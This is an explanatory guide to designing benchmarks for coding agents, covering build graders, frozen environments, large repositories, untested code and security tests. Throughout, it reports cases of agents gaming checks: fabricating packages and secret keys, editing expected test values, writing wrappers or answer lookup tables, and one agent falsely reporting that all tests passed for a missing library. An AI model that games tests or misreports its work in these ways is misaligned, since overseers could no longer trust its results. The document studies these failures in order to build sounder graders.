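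Python projects often produce no binary, so graders check imports and tests instead. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project report, cites Zhou and colleagues' finding that 90% of repositories passed a check that looks for missing imports without running the code, but only 38% passed when the grader imported the dependencies. The setup agent Repo2Run uses test collection, which loads the test files and lists the tests without running them. *MEnvAgent* (2026) also criticizes Repo2Run for not running the tests. An empty package with the right names can be enough to pass test collection.

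Running the tests is better, but agents can pass them by faking the dependencies. Matter built four small projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a private server and the agent had no password. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute or changed the tests. SetupX, running on Qwen3.5 Plus, made them pass in all 16 runs where no rule prohibited this and in 15 of the 24 runs where one did. In a modified public project, it invented a missing secret key, wrote a package that returned the key, and changed the expected answer in the test to match.

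SetupX's verification mostly accepted such fakes. Its final check uses one model-based reviewer to look for faults and another to test each reported fault with a command or two. This helps distinguish a bad setup from a bug in the project, which a simple pass or fail can't do. But in the SetupX evaluation, the reviewers ran on the same model as the agents, and the protocol was developed for SetupX. Its 92% score, 19 points above Claude Code on the same model, is therefore weaker evidence than a result from an independent grader.

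The strongest of these checks is a clean replay, in which the grader rebuilds everything from the agent's source files on a fresh machine. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, does this and ignores any binary left in the workspace. It also runs the agent's code under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. If the task was to set up the machine, the grader also has to replay the agent's setup commands.

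A replay won't catch a fake package that the agent saved with the source code. For `receipts`, the grader could supply its own copy of OpenSSL, build with Brick, and compare the fingerprints of new receipts with known correct values. The grader should also check that it is using its own hidden tests and its own settings for the build command.

### Freezing the environment

Builds depend on packages that other people can change or delete. Zhang and colleagues started with 385 randomly chosen projects, but experts kept only 148. They removed projects that had unobtainable dependencies or missing source files, required the wrong operating system, contained nothing worth building, or produced errors the experts couldn't fix. The final scores therefore cover only projects that a person can still build. After the suite is published, maintainers also have to update each task's container as its dependencies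 change (*EnvAgent*, 2026).

A package that changes can do more damage than one that disappears, because the change may go unnoticed. If zlib's maintainers release a new version between two models' runs, the second model may face a different task. BuildBench downloads a fresh copy of each project at the start of a run, which removes earlier edits, but the suite's builder should also pin the exact commit so that the project owner's later changes don't alter the task.

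The obvious way to freeze a task is to install everything in advance, but this solves the first step for the agent. It's fine for the Brick task, which is about repairing a build file on a machine that already has the libraries. For a task about dependency resolution, the builder should freeze what is available and leave the choice to the agent:

- Fix the exact version of the base system and compiler, but don't install the project's dependencies.
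- Set up a local mirror, a server with copies of the packages that were available on a chosen date. It should include unsuitable versions and plausible alternatives, because a mirror that holds only the reference solution's packages gives away the answer.
- Record a checksum for each package, so that the grader can detect a changed copy.
- Keep the reference solution's lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, where the agent can't read it. If the real project already has a lockfile, leave it in the repository, as the agent would have it at work.

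A cached package left over from preparing the task can hide an undeclared dependency, and an old compiled file can make a broken build look successful. Some companies also share build results between machines through a cache. If that cache contains the result of the reference solution, an agent could download the finished binary. The task builder should clear all of these caches before the agent starts, and the grader should rerun the build without them.

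Before any agent attempts a task, the builder should run the reference solution on a fresh machine with access only to the mirror. Wang and colleagues ran a reference setup script from scratch for each of their 51 tasks, and all passed. A successful run shows that the mirror has everything one solution needs, but an agent may reasonably choose another. The mirror should therefore log every request it can't serve. If a missing package was publicly available on the chosen date, the environment caused the failure, and the builder should add the package and repeat the run.

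An incomplete package mirror can reverse the ranking of two agents, because the one that reports the missing package fails while the one that writes a fake may pass. The instructions should forbid substitutes and give the agent a clear way to stop and report the problem. When Matter did both in a purpose-built setup agent, neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked a package in any of the 16 runs.

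## Testing very large repositories

The bank's coverage table has a row for repositories of more than a million lines, but the suite has no tasks in that row yet. "Large" needs a definition before anyone adds them, because it can refer to four different quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | How it strains an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the surrounding repository | Files and lines | Search: a keyword matches hundreds of files, most of them irrelevant |
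| Size of the required change | Files and lines in the reference solution | Limited context: the agent has to keep many edits consistent after the earlier ones have dropped out of view |
| Distance between the relevant files | Import steps between them, or the number of separate places whose contents the agent must combine | Hidden dependencies: an edit in one directory breaks code in another that the agent never opened |
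| Cost of building and testing | Minutes for a build and for the relevant tests | Slow feedback: the agent can check fewer attempts |

The size of a repository doesn't determine the size of a change. The fix to Django's username check would be just as short in a repository of 50 million lines, and renaming a function that 300 files call is a big change even in a modest project.

These difficulties also make each other worse. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context), and the scaffold drops or summarises older material when the context is full, so a long search leaves less room for the edit. In early runs of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, most of the agents that scored zero either got lost in a large codebase and edited the wrong files, or kept editing test files until time ran out.

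### Bigger programs, more work

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest published fall in scores as repositories get larger. Agents had to translate 21 open-source programs into another programming language, such as the command-line tool jq from C to Go. Every program takes typed commands or web requests, so the same hidden tests can check both the original and the translation.

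| Size of the original | Programs | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 6 | 66.9% |
| 50,000 lines or more | 12 | 15.3% |

(The paper's text counts 7 medium and 11 large programs, but its averages put the accounting program ledger, at 50,000 lines, in the top group.)

These results don't isolate repository size, because the agent has to translate the whole program. A program ten times as long needs roughly ten times as much new code, so the first two quantities in the table grow together. Many agents also stopped early. Codex CLI wrote 1,059 lines for Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines, and translations of the task manager Taskwarrior typically covered 10 to 12 of its more than 52 commands. Lack of time was probably not the main cause, because runs averaged 16 to 39 minutes, depending on the agent, and the limit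 was four hours.

In a pilot, Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests on ten programs, largely because in five cases it wrote a wrapper that ran the original program. A wrapper is about as short for a huge program as for a tiny one, so in those cases a larger program would not have required much more work. Li and colleagues then prohibited wrappers.

The larger programs are harder in other ways. The calculator qalculate, at 211,000 lines, needs an engine for symbolic mathematics, and no agent wrote more than a basic arithmetic evaluator. Individual scores are also noisy, because each agent attempted each program once and one bug can make a translation fail most of its tests. One agent's version of the line-counting tool tokei miscounted by one and passed 3.6% of the tests, while two other agents' versions passed at least 99%.

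The 15.3% figure is relevant to a bank that wants to port an old payment system to a new language, but nearly irrelevant if the bank mostly wants small fixes in a large repository. Even for the port, the figure is dated, although still worth taking seriously, because newer models have since replaced the two in the study (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2).

### Small changes in 48 million lines

*LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 423 resolved issues from LLVM, a collection of compilers and tools for building them. Across the tasks, the repository averages about 145,000 files and 48 million lines, compared with about 6,000 files and 0.9 million lines for the largest repository in SWE-bench. Yet the median reference solution changes only 52 lines in two files.

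Tian and colleagues tested four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1) in two kinds of setting. In the retrieval settings, the model received the issue and some of the code, then wrote a patch without exploring or running anything. The code came either from a keyword search or, in what they call "oracle retrieval", from the files that the reference solution changes. In the agent settings, each model worked in one of three scaffolds for up to 50 turns.

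| Setting | Patch applies | LLVM builds | Issue resolved | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from keyword search | 28.3% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Code from the correct files | 38.0% | 19.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Agents | 37.0% | 22.4% | 6.2% | 10.9% |

The first three columns of percentages are averages. SWE-agent running Grok achieved the best result.

Supplying code from the correct files more than doubled the share of resolved issues, but at least 96% of attempts still failed. Finding the files was therefore a small part of the problem for these models under these rules. Increasing the supplied code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments) raised the average share of resolved issues only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

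Most failures came before any test could run, because the patch didn't apply or LLVM didn't build. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with LLVM's structure and dependencies. This is a reasonable explanation for the failed builds, but a weaker one for the patches that didn't apply. A model that writes out a patch can easily get the surrounding lines wrong, whereas an agent that edits the files directly should nearly always produce a patch that applies. The percentages are shares of all 423 tasks, so some of the agents' invalid patches may be sessions that reached 50 turns without a usable patch. A builder should record those sessions separately from invalid patches.

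Every task in LLVM-Bench uses roughly the same very large repository, so the benchmark can't show how repository size affects scores. It does give some evidence about the effect of the size of the change. Across all settings, the reference solutions averaged 59 lines for resolved issues and 132 for unresolved ones.

Compilers also demand specialist knowledge. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models did 60% worse on LLVM bugs than on ordinary software bugs, and lists complexity, expertise and uninformative bug reports among the difficulties. *Evaluating LLM Agents on LLVM Peephole Optimizations* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with peephole optimisations, which replace a short sequence of instructions with a faster equivalent. Adding one usually takes only a small, local patch, but getting it right requires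 careful reasoning about what programs mean. The bank can therefore infer little from a low LLVM score about how an agent would perform on its own large repository, which contains no compiler.

### Code review in private monorepos

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests code review on company code with a benchmark called CRBugBench. The agent receives a proposed change that introduced a bug in the past and writes a ranked list of problems. It isn't told that the change contains a bug. The agent succeeds if one of its first five findings matches the bug, according to a majority of three model judges.

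The public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 repositories, which average about 3,000 source files. The other 800 tasks come from two monorepos at one large company, which average more than 100,000 source files. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in the public part. Four models were tested on both parts, and their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's code.

The two parts differ in much more than size. The company's code was never public, and it comes from only two repositories, both for online collaboration and productivity software, so two other monorepos might have given a different gap. Most importantly, the bugs differ in kind. A reviewer could see the bug in the changed lines in 46.1% of the public tasks, but in only 22.8% of the company's. Finding the other bugs required other files, knowledge of the project or a running program. This difference accounted for about 20%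 of the gap.

Yang and colleagues also fitted a regression that adjusts for many task properties at once, and found that repository size had no significant effect on the odds of catching a bug. The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines, and about 41% lower for each standard deviation increase in the log of the change's size. Most repositories in the study are far smaller than the two monorepos, so repository size might still matter at 100,000 files.

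Finding the relevant code is also easier in review than in bug fixing, because the proposed change shows the agent where to look. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. An agent that starts from a customer's complaint doesn't have that help, so these results are compatible with agents getting lost in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*.

### Distance without size

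The size of a repository may matter less than the number of separate facts the agent has to combine from it. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) built the RepoReason benchmark to measure this. They took existing tests from seven Python libraries, changed the inputs, ran the tests to get the new correct values, and then hid one value. A task might contain `assert len(cache) == <mask>`, and the agent has to work out the number by reading the repository, without running or editing anything.

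For each of the 2,492 tasks, they traced backwards from the hidden value to the code that determined it. From this trace they computed three measures:

- **Reading load:** the lines in the functions that affected the value.
- **Simulation depth:** the number of execution steps the agent would have to follow.
- **Integration width:** the number of independent inputs that jointly determine the value.

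The repositories range from about 1,200 to over 775,000 lines, but the average reading load is only 394 lines. Researchers can therefore study how hard the reasoning is without treating every line in the repository as part of the task.

All three measures were associated with lower accuracy, but only integration width remained statistically significant after adjusting for the other two. In one failure, the agent had to list paths through a network. It built the network correctly and found the paths, but ignored a setting that limited them to two steps. The adjusted correlation between integration width and success was −0.127, so integration width explains less than 2% of the variation in success. This is evidence that distance matters, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Scores also differed by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models, scored 79.8% on the network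 library and 51.1% on a library for symbolic mathematics.

*FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 957 tasks in which agents try to speed up scientific Python libraries without breaking them. Expert patches for these tasks change an average of 38 lines in about four files. Each task has about 265 timing measurements, which show how one edit affects many parts of a library. An agent's "advantage" is its speedup minus the expert's. All seven combinations of model and scaffold had a negative overall advantage on the 108 tasks used for testing.

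Most agents came closer to the experts when Sehgal and colleagues grouped the timings by function rather than by module. This suggests that agents are better at local improvements than at broad ones. The evidence is fairly weak because the groupings summarise the same edits in different ways and no task has a larger or smaller version. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands scaffold, also showed the opposite pattern, and all the models date from 2025.

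### One change in several repositories

The bank can measure the effect of size more directly by keeping one change and its hidden tests fixed while varying what surrounds them. It needs three versions of each task:

1. A reduced repository, with only the files that the change and its tests need.
2. The full repository.
3. The full repository, with a list of the relevant files in the request.

The reduced repository is the matched control. To build it, the bank can start with the files in the reference solution and add everything they import and every file that loads while the tests run. It should also keep some of the code that calls the changed functions, so that a bad change can still break existing code. If the request tells the agent to follow an existing example, that example should stay too. The hidden tests should then fail on the reduced repository and pass once the reference solution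 is applied.

Suppose the bank builds 40 tasks this way and adds a fourth version, the reduced repository with the same files named. The invented results are:

| | Files not named | Files named |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduced repository** | 28 solved (70%) | 30 solved (75%) |
| **Full repository** | 18 solved (45%) | 25 solved (62.5%) |

The agent solves 10 fewer tasks in the full repository than in the reduced one, a drop of 25 points. Naming the files recovers 7 of those tasks, but the list reveals how widely the fix should spread as well as saving a search. In the reduced repository, where there is little to search, the list still helps with 2 tasks. Searching the larger repository therefore accounts for about 5 of the lost tasks, or 12.5 points. With only the first three versions, the bank might attribute all 7 tasks, or 17.5 points, to search.

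When the files are named, the agent still solves 5 fewer tasks in the full repository than in the reduced one. Perhaps the agent reads too much irrelevant code, misses a hidden dependency or waits longer for its tests. It fails the remaining 10 tasks even in the reduced repository with the files named, so those failures measure the difficulty of the edit itself.

Forty tasks are enough to detect a 25-point drop in the solve rate, but not to estimate reliably how much of it is due to search. If the agent solved 12 tasks only in the reduced repository and 2 only in the full one, the 95% interval for the total drop would run from about 8 to 42 points. The interval for the part due to search, estimated at 12.5 points, could easily extend 20 points in either direction, so the bank would need repeated runs and probably more tasks before using that estimate to justify buying a search tool.

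The agent's log can help distinguish search failures from editing failures. If the agent never opened the relevant file, better search might have helped. If it opened the file but made the wrong edit, telling it which file to open would probably not have helped. *ContextBench* (2026) argues for grading the code that an agent retrieves as well as its final patch, because an agent can pass through trial and error.

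Two differences between the full and reduced repositories could distort the comparison. A patch might break distant code that exists only in the full repository, so the main score should use only tests that run in both, with the extra failures reported separately. The reduced repository will also build faster, so the bank can add a delay to that repository's build and test commands to keep feedback times equal. A separate run without the delay would then show how much slow feedback lowers scores.

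### Builds, checkouts and code search

Running all four versions three times takes 480 sessions, half of them in the full repository. If a full build takes 30 minutes and the agent builds four times per session, builds alone take 480 machine-hours across those 240 sessions. Published costs often leave out builds. For example, the average agent cost of $0.19 per issue in LLVM-Bench covers only the model. The bank can save most of the build time by starting each session from a compiled copy of the unfixed code, so that the agent rebuilds only what it changes.

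Developers in a monorepo often download only part of it, called a partial checkout. The agent should start with the checkout that the bank's developers would have before they know where the bug is, and be able to fetch more. A checkout chosen to fit the reference solution would reveal where the bug is.

Jha and colleagues note that running a company's whole test suite for every candidate task is often too expensive. A build tool that records dependencies can instead list the tests that a change might affect. The grader should select tests based on both the files the agent changed and those changed in the reference solution, since the agent may have broken something elsewhere. The tool can miss dependencies that exist only in configuration files, so the bank should also run the whole suite on a random sample of patches to see how many failures the selected tests miss.

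Teams rarely have an agent search a huge repository by text alone. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* recommends connecting the agent to a language server, the program that lets an editor jump from a function call to its definition. With only text search, the agent may find a different function with the same name. If the bank's developers will give the agent such tools, the suite should include them in both the reduced and the full repository.

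The search index has to match the version of the code in the task, which is one reason Harvest's tasks need periodic replacement. If the snapshot is old but the index is current, a search may return the merged fix. *CodeScaleBench*, a benchmark from Sourcegraph, which sells code search, indexes about 180 copies of repositories made for the benchmark, each fixed at the right version.

That benchmark compares an agent that has the full source and ordinary tools with one that has 13 search tools and no local source. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* reports that the search tools raised F1, a score that combines completeness and precision, by 0.209 on tasks across several repositories and by 0.085 on tasks within one. It is plausible that search tools help more when code is more scattered, but the figures come from the tools' vendor, and the comparison both adds search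 tools and removes the local source. The bank should compare local source alone with the setup it would use, which is probably local source with search tools.

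## Testing agents in repositories without tests

In the bank's sample, 82 of the 200 changes touched code that had no tests, while every benchmark task came with tests. A task built on untested code has no visible tests (tests in the repository that the agent can read and run), but the bank still needs hidden tests to grade the result.

### Four versions of one task

The bank can measure how much visible tests matter by giving an agent the same task with four different sets of visible tests and grading every attempt with the same hidden tests. Suppose payments of £10,000 or more need a second approver, and the task is to lower that limit to £5,000.

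| Condition | Visible tests |
|---|---|
| Full | Twelve tests of payments and refunds, all consistent with the new limit |
| None | No tests, although the agent can run the program and write its own |
| Sparse | Two of the twelve, both about small payments |
| Outdated | The full twelve, plus an old test in which a £7,000 payment needs only one approver |

The hidden tests should check the same requirements as the visible tests, but with different inputs. If they were copies, the agent could read the grading criteria in the full condition but not in the others.

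To create the condition without tests, evaluators have to remove the test files along with the repository's history, saved test data and coverage reports. Otherwise, the agent could restore the tests from the history or infer them from the data and reports. Evaluators should leave the test runner installed, because an engineer working on untested code could still write a test.

Most of the bank's 40 tasks should come from projects that never had tests. Projects with good tests are the easiest source of tasks, but their code was probably written with testing in mind. Untested code is often harder to test, for example because a function reads from a live database. The bank includes new tests for the untested projects. The agent sees some of these tests in the full condition, and the rest are hidden.

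### When the agent can run the grading tests

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared agents that had no tests with agents that could run the grading tests as often as they liked. The agents had to rebuild Microsoft's Fluent UI table, a web component with sortable rows and resizable columns, in a different web framework and deliver it as a library of reusable parts. They could read the original code, which was about 5,800 lines long.

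Two configurations of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5, each attempted the task three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. The grader used 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. In the first condition, the agents had no access to these tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition dropped that warning and some other guidance.

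| Condition | Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with a dead or absent component |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Of the 12 runs with tests available, 11 scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run in which the agent never ran the tests, scored 161. But in 7 of the 12 runs, at least one part of the requested library was missing or did nothing.

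Browser tests need a page to operate, so the agents had to build a demo application around the library, but nothing forced the demo to use the library. Ma and colleagues therefore audited four stateful components: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each, they checked whether the library contained code that stored and updated its state, and whether the demo called that code. A component is called dead here (their label L2) if the library had it but the demo used its own copy, and absent (L1) if only the demo had it. Across the 12 runs, 12 of the 48 components were dead and 8 were absent. In one run, GPT-5.5 delivered a 1,758-line application file with no library at all, and reported that all 222 tests had passed.

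A no-op ablation confirmed the audit. It replaces the body of a library function with code that does nothing, then reruns the tests. One Opus run and one GPT-5.5 run had passed all 29 resizing tests. Disabling the library's resizing function made 12 of the 29 fail for Opus and none for GPT-5.5, whose demo used its own copy. No tests failed when any of the 12 dead components was disabled, but some failed when each of three live components was.

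The zero in the table's first row is less informative than it looks, because the agents without tests never had the chance to bypass their own code. They delivered no demo, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library by hand and connected it to the library themselves. One of the six libraries also had no component for arrow-key navigation, although the audit lists no problem there. The Opus runs took 17 to 27 minutes without tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, so the higher scores with tests probably reflect more work as well as feedback.

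The study shows that this failure happens, but one task, two agents and three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often. Opus used every audited component in all three runs with the warning, so the result evidently depends on the model and perhaps on the wording.

Removing tests changes both what an agent can achieve and what it aims at. The agent gets less feedback, but it also has no list of tests to pass. A 20-point difference between the full and empty conditions would combine the two effects. The bank's checks of the deliverable should also not depend on anything the agent built for the tests. In this study, a grader could have built its own page from each library. That page would have failed wherever a component was absent, and would have tested the dead components for the first time.

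### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses separate sets of visible and hidden tests. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. The programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations to work, and a reference solution passes both sets.

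Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the differences appeared in the hidden ones. The gap between an agent's visible and hidden test scores never exceeded 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on programs over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the abstract gives 28). Code size predicts the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21.

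Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", but it covers two different failures. When asked for a C compiler, Codex once wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept whichever version had the higher visible score. Such exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, a mistake an agent could easily make without trying to exploit the tests. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

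Adding visible tests of combinations didn't reliably help. It cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it on the C compiler task by 25 points and barely changed it on several others. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that results with sparse tests will fall between results with no tests and results with all of them.

A gap does not always appear. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small Python services from precise specifications, five times each. All 15 programs passed all the hidden tests. Small, precisely specified tasks may give a strong agent too few chances to make mistakes.

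### Tests that contradict the request

The outdated condition tests what an agent does when a test conflicts with the request. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such conflicts in tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, by either changing one expected value or adding a check that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, it excludes any altered task that the original patch or an empty patch could still pass. Agents were told to put the specification first and leave the tests alone, so the pass rate measures how often they broke those instructions.

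GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory checks, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input or returned an object that compared as equal to any value.

Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. Letting models stop and flag a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These models all date from 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

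Unlike an impossible test, an outdated test is one that a good engineer would update, so the bank should let the agent edit visible tests, state that the request takes priority, and offer a way to report a conflict. It then uses a hidden test with a £7,000 payment to judge whether the change is correct. It can also run the original outdated test on the finished code. If the old test passes and the hidden one fails, the agent probably kept the old limit to satisfy the test. If both pass, a reviewer should look for code that detects the test. The bank should decide separately how such runs count towards the final score.

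Some outdated tests still pass. For example, a test that a £12,000 payment needs two approvers will pass after the two-approver limit drops, but it no longer checks anything near the limit. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed, because the agents react mainly to failures. The outdated condition should include both failing and passing tests, and the bank should check whether the agent added a test near the new limit.

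### The tests that agents write

An agent without visible tests can write its own. In *Building to the Test*, agents did this in all six runs without tests, but none tested the table in a browser the way a user would operate it. Their libraries missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours.

Two large studies of agent-written tests seem to disagree about their quality. Both examine pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before merging. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, found that 80.2% of agents' changes to test files contained weak checks or none. Milanese and colleagues found that new tests in pull requests with agent involvement had an oracle more often than those in human ones. They measured different things:

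| | Banik and colleagues | Milanese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 86,156 test-file patches in 33,596 agent pull requests | 397,021 new test methods in 35,801 merged pull requests |
| Languages | Many | Java |
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | January 2025 to April 2026 |
| What counts | Comparing a value, or checking for an error, a type or contained content | Any assertion, expected exception or check that a mock object received a call |
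| Human comparison | None | Pull requests from the same repositories |
| Result | 19.8% of patches had a strong check | 93.6% of agent-supported tests and 89.4% of human tests had an oracle |

A test that only asserts that a payment's "approved" flag is true is weak by the first definition but has an oracle by the second. The first study also searched only the lines that a patch added, so if an agent changes the setup of an existing test, the patch can count as having no check even when the file contains many. Newly created files avoid this problem. Among them, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly describes one agent in its first months.

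The second study is better evidence on how agents compare with people. Within the same repository and for tests of equal length, the odds that a new test had an oracle were 1.71 times as high in agent-supported pull requests as in human ones (95% interval 1.29 to 2.26). Part of that difference may arise because human-written tests more often called helper functions (24.8% against 20.6%), and the study didn't count checks inside those helpers.

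Agents' tests can therefore contain a check more often than people's do, but many agents' patches add no strong check. Neither study shows that the checks are correct or would catch a mistake. Sion and April measured more directly whether tests catch mistakes by planting 46 faults in correct versions of their three services. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. The misses tended to involve subtle interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested, such as recognising a retried request after the user starts a new session. The bank can grade agents' tests the same way, by checking that they pass on the reference solution and fail on copies with planted faults.

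### Grading a project that never had tests

For a project without tests, the bank contains the request, the old code and the developers' merged change, but no hidden test suite. One can be built in four steps.

The first is differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. The bank could replay past payments, with customers' details removed, through the agent's version and the reference solution. For payments that the new limit doesn't affect, the old code can also be the reference. This produces thousands of checks with little effort, but the agent's version has to reproduce any bug in the reference that the inputs trigger in order to pass. The comparison also has to ignore harmless differences, such as the wording of a log message.

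Properties can catch some of the reference's bugs. A property is a rule that must hold for every input, such as "no payment of £5,000 or more goes out with fewer than two approvers". A program generates many payments and looks for one that breaks the rule. Even when nobody knows the correct output for a batch, a test can compare two runs. For example, shuffling the batch shouldn't change which payments need a second approver.

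Next, someone who hasn't seen the solution should write tests from the request and the program's public interface. That person should read the code and add more tests only after the first set is final. Sion and April tried this with a model that started without the builder's conversation or tests. Its tests caught 95.4% of the planted faults, compared with 85.1% for the builder's own. They did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and tied on the other 34. The tests written before reading the code accounted for most of the detections, and writing them also exposed ambiguities in the specification. A model from another company caught 85.1%, so starting fresh seems to have mattered more than changing providers, although that comparison involves just one pair of models. On one of the three services, the independent tests caught no more than the builder's.

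Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the independently written tests required incorrect behavior. A bug in the harness was a bigger problem. It made valid tests fail on every program, including the correct one, and accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had looked invalid. The bank should therefore run every hidden test on the reference solution first, especially since faulty grading tests are also a known problem in public benchmarks.

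The last step is review by people, for questions that tests can't settle. A reviewer can see that the new limit is in a demo script instead of the payment module, or that nobody could maintain the patch. Two engineers should judge the patches separately, using the same written criteria and without knowing which agent or condition produced them. Suppose they review 40 patches. Both accept 22, both reject 12, and each accepts 3 that the other rejects. They agree on 34 of 40, or 85%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

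κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each engineer accepts 25 of the 40 patches, so pₑ = 0.625² + 0.375² ≈ 0.53, and κ is about 0.68. For comparison, two of the researchers behind *All Smoke, No Alarm* reached 0.77 when they sorted 384 patches into their categories.

The bank should review the six disputed patches again, because the request may be ambiguous. A third engineer can decide whether each patch is acceptable, but the bank should also report how much the six affect the agent's acceptance rate. The rate is 55% if all six count as failures and 70% if they all count as successes.

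## Grading security-sensitive code

Suppose a bank's customers can download a PDF receipt for each payment. The tests log in as a customer, request one of that customer's receipts and check the PDF. They would pass even if the code never checked who owned the receipt, which would let any customer read other customers' receipts.

Functional tests check that permitted behaviour works, while security requires that forbidden behaviour is impossible. A dozen examples can cover permitted behaviour fairly well, but a secure program must withstand every input an attacker might choose. Passing a set of tests therefore doesn't prove that a program is secure, although failing one can prove that it is insecure.

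An attack can produce output that looks harmless. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two programs that receive a request for a file outside the permitted folder. Both return nothing and exit normally, but one rejects the path while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail. The grader can tell them apart only by looking at what each program did.

Agents' own tests often have the same gap. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) describes a task in which Kimi K3 wrote a program that imports configuration files and tested it with 33 checks. These covered corrupt files but not malicious ones. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a loader that creates whatever objects the file specifies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed every test.

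### Making a task from an old vulnerability

*BaxBench* (2025) combined 28 descriptions of web backends (the server side of a website) with 14 frameworks, for 392 tasks. Even the best of its 11 models rarely wrote a backend that was both correct and secure. These tasks start from scratch, but most work at a company changes existing code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from open-source projects. In each case, the developers' original version of the feature was vulnerable. With Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, 57% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% were secure.

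SusVibes starts from the code just before the developers fixed the flaw. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, object that the flaw usually entered the project earlier, so the agent doesn't face the situation in which a person made the mistake. They reconstruct that situation in four steps:

1. Take a fixed vulnerability with a known exploit, here a saved input that triggers the flaw.
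2. Trace the lines changed by the fix back to the commit that probably introduced the flaw.
3. Run the exploit on three versions. It should succeed on the suspected commit, and fail on both the version before it and the fixed version.
4. Restore the version before that commit and request the original feature, without mentioning security.

Of 4,993 vulnerabilities, 254 had their origin confirmed and 105 were kept as tasks. All are memory-safety flaws in C and C++, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Because so few vulnerabilities made it through this process, a bank with several dozen recorded flaws would probably have to trace most of them by hand.

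Task requests are easy to write badly. One task comes from rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images. The request was to raise values that were too low and "ensure (with an assert)" that none were too high. An assert stops the program when its condition is false, so an image with an excessive value could crash the program, which was the flaw. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the request, and its patch counted as vulnerable. Chen and colleagues give this request as an example of acceptable, security-neutral wording, but it describes the flawed design.

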